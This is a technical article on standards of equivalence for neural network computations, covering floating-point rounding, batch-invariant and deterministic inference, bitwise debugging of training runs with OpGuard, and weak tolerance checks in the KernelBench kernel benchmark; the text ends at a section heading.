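# Standards of equivalence for neural network computations: bitwise identity, numerical tolerance, output distribution and equality at initialization

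## What can be compared when a neural network pipeline changes

A neural network pipeline is the set of programs that trains a network and then runs it. Engineers constantly rewrite these programs, usually to make them faster, and AI agents now do some of this work. The new version should do the same job as the old one, which serves as the reference, and its author typically says that the change "preserves behavior". This can mean several things, such as that the two programs return identical bits, or that they follow the same formula but return slightly different numbers. Passing a test for one kind of equivalence is often weak evidence of another.

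This confusion can do real damage in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Typically one program (the inference engine) generates the text and another (the training engine) computes the update. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) describes how two mathematically identical engines still assign different probabilities to the same text, and how ignoring this difference biases the update. A team that accepts a faster kernel or a new inference method as "behavior-preserving" may therefore change what its model learns, unless the check behind that claim covered the quantities that training uses.

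### From an input to the next token

A neural network is a function whose output depends on its input and on a store of numbers, the weights, which training sets. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, give an example small enough to work by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first layer computes

z₁ = −2x₁ + x₂ + 1 and z₂ = x₁ + 2x₂ + 1,

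then replaces negative values with zero to get h₁ and h₂. The second layer computes

y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ + 2 and y₂ = −h₁ − 2h₂ + 2.

The multipliers and the added constants are the weights. For the input (1, 0), z is (−1, 2), h is (0, 2) and the output is (0, −2). This calculation is a forward pass, and the arrays computed along the way, such as h, are intermediate tensors.

A large language model does the same kind of arithmetic with billions of weights. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is one number for every token in its vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

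pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₐ exp(zₐ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them. The program then picks a token, either by sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities, or by greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit. It appends the token to the text and runs the next forward pass on the longer text, so changing one token changes the input to every later pass.

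Training adds a loss, a number that measures how bad the output was. A backward pass through the layers computes the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. A gradient step then changes each weight w to w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. This moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The next step starts from the updated weights.

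On a GPU, all of this runs as kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix product. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPU groups parallel threads into blocks of 128 to 1,024, and that each block computes one tile of the output. A matrix product consists largely of long sums. How a kernel divides a sum among threads determines the order in which the numbers are added, and that order can affect the result in floating-point arithmetic.

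### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of these numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. The exponent bits set the range of sizes a format can hold, and the mantissa bits set how finely it can distinguish values of similar size. Three formats are common in work on neural networks.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Next number above 1 | Largest value | 1.00012 rounds to |
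|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 1.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.00012004 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | about 1.000977 | 65,504 | 1 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 1.007812 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1 |

FP32 has about seven decimal digits of precision. BF16 keeps FP32's range in half the space, but its values are spaced much further apart. The spacing also grows with the size of the number. In BF16 it is about 0.0078 between 1 and 2, and 0.125 between 16 and 32, so two BF16 logits near 20 are either equal or at least 0.125 apart.

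Floating-point addition is not associative, because rounding after every operation makes the result depend on how the numbers are grouped. *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP16. Above 2048, FP16 can represent only even numbers. The sum 2048 + 1 therefore falls halfway between 2048 and 2050, and the tie-breaking rule rounds it to 2048, so (2048 + 1) − 2048 = 0. FP16 can represent every whole number up to 2048 in magnitude, so 1 − 2048 is exactly −2047, and 2048 + (1 − 2048) = 1.

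A more precise number format makes differences caused by the order of addition smaller and rarer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. In FP32 the results agree. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0078, but adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1 because each is too small to change the total. FP32 results can also depend on order. In the paper's other example, adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders gives different bits in both formats. Longer sums offer more opportunities for such differences. A test in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shuffles eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, ten thousand times and finds 102 different totals.

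Results can differ without a bug or any randomness. A kernel may return the same bits every time it runs on the same input, yet return different bits from another kernel for the same operation. Its result for a request may also change when the server processes that request alongside different ones. A kernel whose results don't change in this way has batch invariance. *Numerical accuracy* (2026), part of the documentation for the machine learning library PyTorch, therefore does not guarantee bitwise agreement between mathematically identical computations.

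### The four parts of an equivalence claim

A usable claim of equivalence specifies what was compared, the relation between the two versions, the inputs for which that relation holds, and the environment that stayed fixed. An example of a complete claim is "The new attention kernel gives the same logits, bit for bit, as the old one on these 500 prompts, on one A100 GPU with this software version and batch size."

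One can compare the weights, the intermediate tensors, the output probabilities, the token sequences, or the models that training produces. Weights are the easiest to compare and among the least informative. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes a case in which the training library and the serving engine could hold the same weights and still compute different results. The serving side rounded some attention values to an 8-bit format when it stored them, and the training library applied a lower bound to one quantity, which the serving kernel did not do.

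Whether two pipelines appear equivalent depends on which outputs are compared. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. The researchers ran an 8-billion-parameter model called Jais on both, with the same weights and inputs. Only 9.3% of its logits matched bit for bit, but 93.5% of its greedy responses were identical. Those responses averaged 12.5 tokens, which left little room to diverge. With a different model, OLMoE, and responses of 1,024 tokens, about a third matched. The team also trained a small student model to copy OLMoE's probabilities, once with OLMoE running on each vendor's hardware and everything else fixed. The two students' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, differed by 0.2 percentage points, but the students gave different answers to 431 questions (3.1% of the total), which a comparison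 of scores alone would miss. Both students scored barely above chance, and reordering the training data changed 2,445 answers, so the hardware effect is real but modest.

The equivalence relation specifies how alike the objects must be. Eleftheriadis and colleagues define several, from strict equality of outputs down to agreement on which output is largest. The outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) are not equal, but they meet the looser standard because the second value is the largest in both. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) includes a still looser relation, semantic equivalence, under which a paraphrase counts as the same output. Engineers also often use a looser standard, accepting loss curves or accuracies that look alike.

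A proof of equivalence covers every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs it runs. Suppose the reference kernel caps every value at 10 and an optimized version omits the cap. If no test input produces a value above 10, the two agree on every test, however strict the comparison. Driscoll and colleagues single out a dropped clipping step as a mistake that tests may miss and that people and AI agents could plausibly make. Rare inputs can also expose faults in production. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a training run at ByteDance in which a faulty kernel corrupted a few rows of a table, but only when unusual patterns of tokens came up. The run went past 3,000 steps before an alert sounded. They claim that an exact match between two runs shows equivalence only "for that input". *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) likewise classes comparisons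 of tensors within a tolerance as empirical evidence rather than formal proof.

The environment includes the type and number of GPUs, the library versions, the batch size, the number format, the random seeds and the choice of kernel. Yuan and colleagues ran one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, with greedy decoding in BF16. Its accuracy on a set of contest mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. In FP32 the variation disappeared. PyTorch does not guarantee bitwise-identical results across releases or even individual commits, so a software update can change a result that was previously reproducible bit for bit. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, compared two standard kernels for the same 8-bit operation on one GPU. Their outputs matched bitwise at 8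 of a small model's 196 layers, and the greedy text differed on all eight prompts.

### Five standards

*Bitwise identity* holds when every compared number has the same bits in both computations. Checking it requires no threshold. This standard distinguishes even positive zero from negative zero, which are numerically equal but differ in one bit.

*Numerical tolerance* allows outputs to differ by less than a chosen amount ε. If f is the reference and f′ the changed version, then ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ < ε must hold for every input x, where the bars denote a measure of distance, such as the largest difference in any one output. No single ε suits every tensor. Zhou and colleagues point out that a difference of 10⁻⁴ may be harmless in a logit but indicate a serious bug in a loss.

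Two programs have *equality in exact arithmetic* when they would give the same outputs for the same inputs if no number were rounded. For example, plain softmax divides exp(xᵢ) by the sum of all the exponentials, while FlashAttention, a fast attention kernel, tracks the largest input M and uses exp(xᵢ − M) instead. The two versions are equal because the factor exp(−M) cancels from the numerator and denominator. Driscoll and colleagues built a tool that proves such pairs equal as formulas over the real numbers. They also note that optimized kernels are almost never bitwise equal to their references, because most optimizations reorder the arithmetic.

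Two systems that make random choices have *distributional equality* when they produce every possible output with the same probability, though individual samples may differ. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023) proves this for a method in which a faster draft model proposes tokens and the target model, whose output is wanted, accepts or replaces them. The abstract also uses the phrase "identical outputs", but for random samples the theorem guarantees only identical distributions. The *Speculative Decoding* documentation page for vLLM, a widely used inference engine, limits the guarantee to "the precision limits of hardware numerics".

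*Equality at initialization* means that two networks compute the same function before further training, though they may differ after it. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) proves it for six ways of enlarging a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. The simplest amounts to adding a third hidden value h₃ to the two-input network above, with a weight of zero in both y₁ and y₂. The output stays the same whatever h₃ is. The new weights are added so that training can then change them from zero.

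### Which standards imply which

When two networks are compared by their logits on all inputs, bitwise identity implies agreement within any positive tolerance, provided the values are finite. It also implies equal output distributions if both systems pass their logits to the same sampling rule. Equality in exact arithmetic implies equal output distributions under the same condition, but only on an ideal machine that never rounds. If the networks are compared at their starting weights, bitwise identity implies equality at initialization for the functions as the machine computes them, while equality in exact arithmetic implies it for the formulas.

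The remaining implications fail.

| What holds | What can still fail | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise identity | Equality in exact arithmetic | In FP16, x + 0.0001 rounds back to x for every x from 1 to 2 |
| Equality in exact arithmetic | Bitwise identity | (2048 + 1) − 2048 and 2048 + (1 − 2048) in FP16 |
| Equality in exact arithmetic | Numerical tolerance; distributional equality on a real machine | Four softmax inputs of 100 in FP32: the plain version overflows and returns no valid number, the FlashAttention version returns 0.25 for each |
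| Numerical tolerance | Bitwise identity; equality in exact arithmetic | Outputs 1 and 1.001 with a tolerance of 0.01 |
| Numerical tolerance | The same greedy token | Logits (10.00, 9.99) and (9.99, 10.00) with a tolerance of 0.02 |
| Numerical tolerance | Distributional equality; equality at initialization | Two-token logits (0, 0) and (0.01, 0) with a tolerance of 0.02: the first token's probability is 50% in one and about 50.25% in the other |
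| Distributional equality | The same text | Two samplers that each pick "yes" or "no" with probability one half disagree half the time |
| Distributional equality | Bitwise identity, tolerance, exact equality or equality at initialization of the logits | The second network adds 5 to every logit |
| Equality at initialization | Bitwise identity or tolerance at the start | The FP16 pair in the second row, with a tolerance of 0.5, as the outputs of two untrained networks |
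| Equality at initialization | Every other standard after training | w · x and a · b · x, with all weights equal to 1 |

Yuan and colleagues show the greedy token swapping in real output from two BF16 runs of one model. Where the answers diverge, one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it continued with "have" instead. Greedy decoding does make output distributions easier to compare. Leviathan and colleagues treat it as sampling from a distribution that puts all its probability on the top token, and two such distributions can be equal only if they pick the same token.

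Another weakness of tolerance, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues note, is that it need not be transitive. With a tolerance of ε, if version B differs from version A by 0.8ε, and C differs from B by 0.8ε in the same direction, both comparisons pass even though C differs from A by 1.6ε. If a team checks each release only against the previous one, its releases can drift any distance from the first.

A small example illustrates the last row of the table. Let one network compute w · x and the other a · b · x, with w = a = b = 1. They return the same bits for every x. Now take one gradient step at x = 1, with a learning rate and loss such that w falls by 0.1. The derivatives for a and b are the same as for w at this point, so each of them also falls by 0.1. The first network now multiplies its input by 0.9 and the second by 0.81. Even a bitwise comparison of their outputs before the step could not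 have revealed this difference, because the networks compute the same function at the initial weights but depend on their weights differently. Two kernels that share one formula in both inputs and weights would still agree after the step in exact arithmetic, because their derivatives would be equal too.

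## Bitwise identity: how it is achieved and what it shows

The meaning of a bitwise match depends on which two computations are compared. Run-to-run determinism, where a program returns the same bits every time it runs on the same input, is a weaker property than bitwise identity between two implementations.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, demonstrated the difference with two short programs. One multiplied the same pair of BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time. The other computed a single row of a matrix product both on its own and as part of a 2,048-row batch. Each method was repeatable, but their results differed by up to 1,669.25. The outputs could be very large, since the matrix entries ran from −1000 to 1000 and each output summed 4,096 products.

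On a server, the number of rows depends on how many other people's requests arrive at the same time. A user can therefore get different answers to the same prompt even if all the engine's kernels are deterministic. Batch invariance prevents this, but testing for it still only compares an engine with itself.

### Why bits differ, and the remedies

Atomic additions are the one common cause of nondeterminism between runs. Suppose 100 GPU cores each hold a number to be summed. With atomic additions, each core adds its number to a shared total when it finishes. The hardware guarantees that every number is added but not the order, so the rounding can change from run to run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested unmodified inference engines on many models and found this problem only in certain kernels that unpack weights stored as integers. The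 same 8-billion-parameter model gave repeatable results with one such kernel but not with another.

Atomic additions are more common in the backward pass, where many cores contribute to the same gradient. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large open-weight models, describes a remedy for attention gradients in which each of the GPU's processors accumulates into its own buffer and a final step adds the buffers in a fixed order.

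Batch size affects the bits because fast libraries divide the work differently for large and small batches. When a matrix product has many rows, each core can compute its own tile of the output, including every sum in it. With few rows, some cores would sit idle, so the library splits each long sum among several cores and then adds the partial sums, a technique called split-K. Small batches may also use a different hardware instruction, which adds numbers in a different order. The simplest remedy is to compile one configuration and use it for every batch size. Thinking Machines did this, and its code ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library. The DeepSeek team replaced cuBLAS with its own library and dropped split-K in most cases. It reports that, after further optimization, its library matches or beats the speed of split-K in most major scenarios.

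The slowdown can be much larger for some shapes. In the worst case that *CoRun* (2026) measured, a batch-invariant matrix product took 36.2 times as long as the standard one. CoRun instead pads batches to a fixed size, which lets it keep most of the fast kernels. This works because most optimized kernels already have a weaker property than batch invariance, which is that a token's result stays the same when the token moves to another position in a batch of the same shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch. In its tests, the target request's tokens and 20 highest logits at every step were identical regardless of which other requests ran beside it.

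Attention needs more care. Each new token attends to all earlier ones, whose intermediate results the engine keeps in the KV cache. For a long text, the kernel splits this cache among cores and combines their partial results. A typical kernel sets the number of splits to keep the GPU busy, so the grouping changes with the load. A cache of 1,000 tokens, for example, might be divided into four splits of 250 or two of 500. Thinking Machines fixes the split size instead of the number of splits. With a size of 256, the same cache always divides into three splits of 256 tokens and one of 232.

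The engine must also cut long prompts in consistent places. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a deterministic mode for the open-source engine SGLang, gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens. The engine processes at most 8,192 tokens at a time, and the attention kernel works in pieces of 2,048. An ordinary scheduler would process the whole first prompt together with the first 2,192 tokens of the second. That cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second piece, at a point that depends on the length of the first prompt. The deterministic mode cuts prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens.

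The number of GPUs that share a layer matters too. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of a layer's weights. In some layers, the GPUs compute different outputs, and their number has no effect on the bits. In others, each GPU computes part of every sum, and the GPUs then add their partial results:

XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

Here X is the input, W is the weights and C is the number of GPUs. If four FP16 products, 2048, 1, 1 and 1, are summed in FP16, one GPU that adds them from left to right gets 2048, because rounding discards each 1 in turn. If two GPUs add two products each, they get 2048 and 2, which add up to 2050. Real kernels usually accumulate in FP32, where such differences are smaller.

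Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this with a fixed binary tree. A single GPU also adds neighboring pairs before combining them, so it gets 2050 as well, and a larger group of GPUs follows the same tree. They ran the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on contest mathematics problems with 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs and three batch sizes, keeping the random seeds fixed. In plain BF16, the 12 configurations produced 12 different outputs for every problem. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average to 7.87, and adding the tree reduced it to 1. Without the tree, the kernels were batch-invariant only on one or two GPUs, which would allow one output for each of those GPU counts and up to three each for four and eight GPUs, or at most eight in all.

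Batch-invariant kernels are not enough if the engine chooses which kernel to run based on the batch. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard engines do this in several places. FlashAttention-3, for example, sets both its tile width and its number of splits from the batch. It isn't possible to tell from the source code which of these choices affect the bits. In one case, two tile widths gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities. In another, 18 tuned configurations for the same operation all gave exactly the same results as the one that SGLang's deterministic mode uses. Measuring every FlashAttention-3 configuration once would take a four-GPU machine nearly five days.

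Detent avoids the measurement by treating the selection code as a graph that runs from the properties of the batch to the choice of kernel. A solver looks for the smallest set of values that, if held constant, would leave no path between the two. For attention in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the graph had 8,076 values, and fixing three of them was enough. A tuner then picks the fastest permitted constants for the expected traffic, and these don't change while the engine serves requests.

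### What batch invariance buys and costs

In September 2025, Thinking Machines used greedy decoding to generate 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. There were 80 distinct completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, so a test on 100-token answers would have missed the problem. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other 8 with "New York City". When the model ran with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

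The cost has varied widely between systems.

| Source | Setting | Cost compared with the ordinary engine |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Qwen3-8B in vLLM, 1,000 requests on one GPU | 55 seconds against 26, or 42 with a better attention kernel |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B in SGLang, 256 requests on one GPU | 24% to 55% more time, and 34% on average with the two faster attention libraries |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek's own kernels | "minimal" overall and negligible for generating tokens |
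| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B on four GPUs, with results also independent of the number of GPUs | 22% to 63% more time |
| Xin and colleagues | Two larger models on four GPUs, in vLLM and SGLang | 1.04 to 1.17 times the latency per token, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes |

These figures come from different loads and baselines, so they can't be ranked directly. Some of the most extreme ratios in the Detent tests come from overloaded runs in which the queue kept growing. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a throughput loss of up to 52% for SGLang's mode on Llama-3 models. Still, the Detent and DeepSeek results suggest that much of the early slowdown came from conservative kernels rather than batch invariance itself. Detent's low figure depends on tuning. With constants chosen for a different kind of traffic, one test took 4.17 times as long.

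Batch invariance makes answers reproducible, but there is little evidence that it makes them more accurate. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a 30-billion-parameter model at three load levels. In ordinary SGLang, the text changed with the load on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. In the deterministic mode, the text never changed, and accuracy was 93.6%.

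### Testing the claim of determinism

LMSYS tested its deterministic mode by running Qwen3-8B 50 times under different batching conditions and counting distinct outputs. The ordinary mode produced as many as 18 in one test, while the deterministic mode always produced one. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, later applied a stricter test to newer versions of SGLang and vLLM. They compared complete logit vectors bit by bit while varying the batch, how the engine divided a prompt into chunks, and whether it reused cached work from an earlier request. In a further test, they computed logits for the same positions twice, first while generating text token by token and then by reading the finished text in a single pass.

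| Engine mode, attention library and model | Different batches | Different chunks | Generating or reading | Cached work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM batch-invariant, FlashAttention-3, Llama3.1-8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton, Llama3.1-8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, FlashAttention-3, Gemma3-4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
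| SGLang deterministic, FlashAttention-3, Gemma3-4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |

Each cell gives the number of comparisons in which every bit matched. The second row shows how narrow batch invariance is. SGLang's Triton library passed every batch comparison, but it used different arithmetic for generating and for reading, so the logits from the two almost never matched. On Gemma, even the batch comparisons failed. Qin and colleagues trace some of these failures to FlashAttention-3, which applies a certain mask or not depending on a length limit for the whole batch. Whether the mask is applied also changes how the kernel groups its sums.

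These results show that a "deterministic" setting is deterministic only for certain combinations of model, attention library and scheduling. Qin and colleagues point out that the results don't necessarily reveal bugs. They also don't contradict the LMSYS test, which covered another model and compared finished outputs rather than logits. Xin and colleagues found a similar gap in sampling. SGLang's deterministic mode passed all their batch tests under greedy decoding, but its seeded random samples changed in all 20 tests where a neighboring request used a different sampling rule.

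Qin and colleagues also defined determinism for the whole engine. An engine is deterministic if, for any two executions with the same model and configuration, and two requests with the same prompt and starting sampler state, the logits and tokens agree bit for bit at every position that both executions reach. They built an engine called Vosti to meet this definition and checked two proofs by computer. One shows that scheduling and caching never change what a kernel receives for a given request, and the other shows that each kernel then applies the same operations in the same order. The proofs cover untested batches and schedules, but they apply to one fixed configuration and assume that the compiler and GPU work as modeled.

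### What must stay fixed to reproduce a run

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted outside inspectors to be able to check what an AI operator had computed. Batch-invariant kernels would help, but an operator can also keep its fast kernels and record the batch size for each forward pass, so that an inspector can repeat the computation under the same conditions. To find out which conditions matter, Cankaya ran several models on rented NVIDIA GPUs, typically with 10,000-token prompts, and compared log-probabilities and internal vectors.

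| Condition | Must it match? |
|---|---|
| GPU model | Yes, although two physical cards of the same model agreed |
| Software versions | Yes in general. Moving from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 changed internal values by 1% to 5%, but 12.8 and 12.9 agreed on the A100 GPU |
| Number format and kernel variant | Yes |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | Yes |
| Number of GPUs when each holds different whole layers | No |
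| Minor firmware version | No |
| Batch size | Usually, but not when reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens |
| Text of the other requests in the batch | No |

When an engine mixes requests whose prompts it is still processing with requests it is already generating text for, the record must also include each request's status and length. The results cover only inference on NVIDIA GPUs.

The GPU model has to match unless the other machine imitates its circuits, which fix part of the order of addition. Cankaya wrote a program that does this on an ordinary processor, and it matched all 71 million values captured from one attention block on a 4,000-token input. The program had to copy the order in which the kernel added tiles, the way the GPU drops low-order bits, and the GPU's approximations for exponentials, one of which needed a 4-gigabyte lookup table. It also had to merge a multiplication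 and an addition into one step, as the compiler had done, because merging them removes a rounding.

Bitwise identity between two implementations therefore requires the same roundings in the same order, but not the same code. The DeepSeek team can make kernels written in a language called TileLang match hand-written versions bit for bit. They align the compiler's simplification rules with those of NVIDIA's compiler and fix the data layouts that affect the order of addition. The same approach can make a training engine and an inference engine agree exactly, which is useful in reinforcement learning. An engineer who changes only how data moves or how threads are scheduled can use a bitwise match as the acceptance test, because such changes should not change the arithmetic.

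### Finding the first difference between two training runs

Zhou and colleagues, who built OpGuard to find faults in training at ByteDance, describe three levels of comparison between a suspect run and a reference run. *Behavior alignment* means overall measures such as accuracy or the loss curve look statistically consistent. *Numerical alignment* means corresponding tensors agree within a tolerance, and *bitwise alignment* means they agree exactly, in both the forward and the backward pass.

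They call numerical alignment "inherently ambiguous". When two tensors differ slightly, the cause may be a harmless change in the order of addition or a real bug, and the size of the difference doesn't show which. A looser tolerance produces fewer false alarms but can hide a small, systematic error, such as a few missing rows in a gradient. Unlike a fixed tolerance for the whole model, bounds calculated for a particular input can reduce this ambiguity.

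A bitwise mismatch would be just as ambiguous if harmless differences were still present, so OpGuard first tries to remove them. It imposes three conditions:

- *Comparable replay.* Both runs must implement the same mathematics and start from the same checkpoint, data and random seeds. They may use different kernels or even different training frameworks.
- *Controlled nondeterminism.* OpGuard fixes the random draws, the order of the data, the choice of library kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their sums. It deliberately leaves thread timing alone. A correct kernel should return the same bits whatever the timing, so a difference that remains is treated as a sign of a bug.
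- *Model-level boundaries.* OpGuard compares the inputs and outputs of operations that every faithful implementation must perform, such as a linear layer or an attention block. It ignores temporary buffers, which a compiler may rename or remove.

Each run then becomes a sequence of boundaries, each with a tensor state. OpGuard matches the boundaries of the two runs in order and finds the longest initial stretch of pairs whose tensor states have the same bits. Engineers can start looking for the cause at the first pair that differs. Saving every tensor would make training about 3,000 times slower, so OpGuard stores a short fingerprint of each one and compares full tensors only when fingerprints disagree. If two different tensors have the same fingerprint, OpGuard will wrongly treat them as identical.

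The first visible sign of a faulty kernel can be very small, as in the ByteDance case described earlier. The kernel computed gradients for the embedding table, which holds a vector for each token. Its bug, which had been in PyTorch for seven years, was a race between threads that occasionally corrupted a few rows. The loss, which was between 4 and 5, matched the reference exactly at step 3,080 and differed by about 0.00001 at step 3,081. Engineers had spent five days rerunning the job and swapping kernels without finding the cause. When the bug returned in a later run, an early version of OpGuard pointed to the next operation that read the corrupted table, and one more targeted test identified the kernel.

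OpGuard has since helped diagnose 20 production failures at ByteDance. In the 11 cases with reliable records, finding the cause by hand had taken between four hours and 14 days, compared with the 5 to 30 minutes engineers estimated with OpGuard. It also found 21 machines whose hardware was silently corrupting data, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks. The default debugging mode makes training take about 1.28 times as long, the full mode 1.82 times, and the mode that only checks for faulty hardware about 1.01 times. On a new model or type of hardware, engineers usually have to dismiss 2 to 10 harmless mismatches first, such as those in padding that nothing reads.

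The evidence against tolerances is good but imperfect. When the researchers replaced exact comparison with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, OpGuard located 10 of the 20 bugs exactly, and with 10⁻³ it located 7. They also switched off the controls on nondeterminism in those trials, so the tolerance was not the only change. TTrace, a separate tool that uses calibrated tolerances, detected 11 of the 20. It missed faults that changed only a few numbers by very small amounts, which are the kind a tolerance would be expected to miss.

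### Limits of a bitwise match

A bitwise match covers only the inputs and environment tested. The ByteDance job's loss still matched the reference exactly more than 3,000 steps in, although the faulty kernel was already in place. A change of scale can also hide a fault. One failure appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the replay left out the one machine with bad hardware. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat a smaller replay as a way to find bugs faster, not as proof that there are none.

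Requiring bitwise identity also preserves the reference's mistakes. If the old kernel drops a row, a new kernel passes only if it drops the same row. When two runs disagree, the mismatch shows where they differ but not which is right. For example, two training frameworks at ByteDance excluded different tokens from the loss, and an engineer still had to decide which rule was intended. Run-to-run determinism is even weaker evidence of correctness. Qin and colleagues note that an engine that returned zero for every logit would satisfy their definition of it.

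Bitwise identity can reject a program that is more accurate than the reference. In the FP16 example above, the exact sum of 2048, 1, 1 and 1 is 2051. Suppose the reference adds from left to right and returns 2048, while a new kernel adds in pairs and returns 2050. The new kernel fails the test, although its error is a third as large. A team that wants to use such a kernel needs a test that allows some difference.

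## Agreement within a numerical tolerance

A test that allows some difference needs a rule for how much. The usual rule takes each output number o and the matching number r from the reference, and requires that

|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol · |r|

The relative tolerance, rtol, allows larger differences for larger reference values. The absolute tolerance, atol, matters near zero, where a relative tolerance alone would allow almost none. A tensor passes only if every element passes. PyTorch's testing function has default values for each number format:

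| Format | rtol | atol | Allowed difference from a reference of 20 | rtol compared with one rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.0000013 | 0.00001 | 0.000036 | 22 times |
| FP16 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.02001 | 2 times |
| BF16 | 0.016 | 0.00001 | 0.32001 | 4 times |

The last column divides rtol by the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause. drisspg (2025) calculated these ratios in a blog post and found no good explanation for PyTorch's exact values. BF16 values near 20 are 0.125 apart, so the default test accepts five different outputs for a reference value of 20, from 19.75 to 20.25.

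### Tolerances larger than the answer

KernelBench is a widely used benchmark in which language models write GPU kernels to replace PyTorch operations. It runs each kernel on five random inputs of one fixed shape and applies the rule above. Both tolerances were originally 0.01. The current code keeps that value for FP16 and BF16 and uses 0.0001 for FP32.

One of its problems is a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in a row sum to 1, so they average 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. A tolerance of 0.01 is about 4,000 times that average, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. The stricter FP32 tolerance is still 39 times the average output, so zeros pass under it too.

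This has happened with real kernels. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) report two wrong softmax kernels among their own results. One applied softmax separately to each 1,024-element piece of a row, so its rows summed to 384 instead of 1. Its outputs averaged about 0.001, which was hundreds of times too large, but the error was well within the tolerance of 0.01. For two days, the researchers treated its 1.74-fold speedup as their best result. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283-fold speedup. They investigated it only because no kernel for this operation could move data through memory that fast.

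They suggest measuring the error relative to the whole output instead:

‖o − r‖ / ‖r‖ < 0.02

Here the bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. An output of all zeros has an error of exactly 1 on this measure, however small the correct values are. They also check properties that the operation must have, such as softmax rows summing to 1.

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, estimated how often KernelBench's check misses faulty kernels. They used fixed rules to introduce one small fault at a time into correct kernels for 188 problems, and kept the 7,384 faulty versions that at least one valid input could expose. With both tolerances at 0.01, the official check missed 16.9% of them. It missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but 78.6% of precision faults. It missed 169 of the 183 faults that stored a result in FP16 on its way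 to the output. These rates depend on the mix of artificial faults, so they don't measure how often a model's kernel is wrong.

Faulty kernels can pass partly because of the test inputs. KernelBench draws them from between 0 and 1, so a kernel can leave out the step that replaces negative values with zero and still match the reference exactly. These inputs also can't make an exponential overflow, so the tests never catch a softmax that doesn't subtract the maximum to prevent overflow. Drawing more inputs from the same range wouldn't help. Du and colleagues found that two well-chosen inputs per problem caught 98.0% of the faults at the same tolerance, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs. The chosen inputs caught 94.8% of the faults that the researchers had set aside when choosing them.

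### How much error correct code can make

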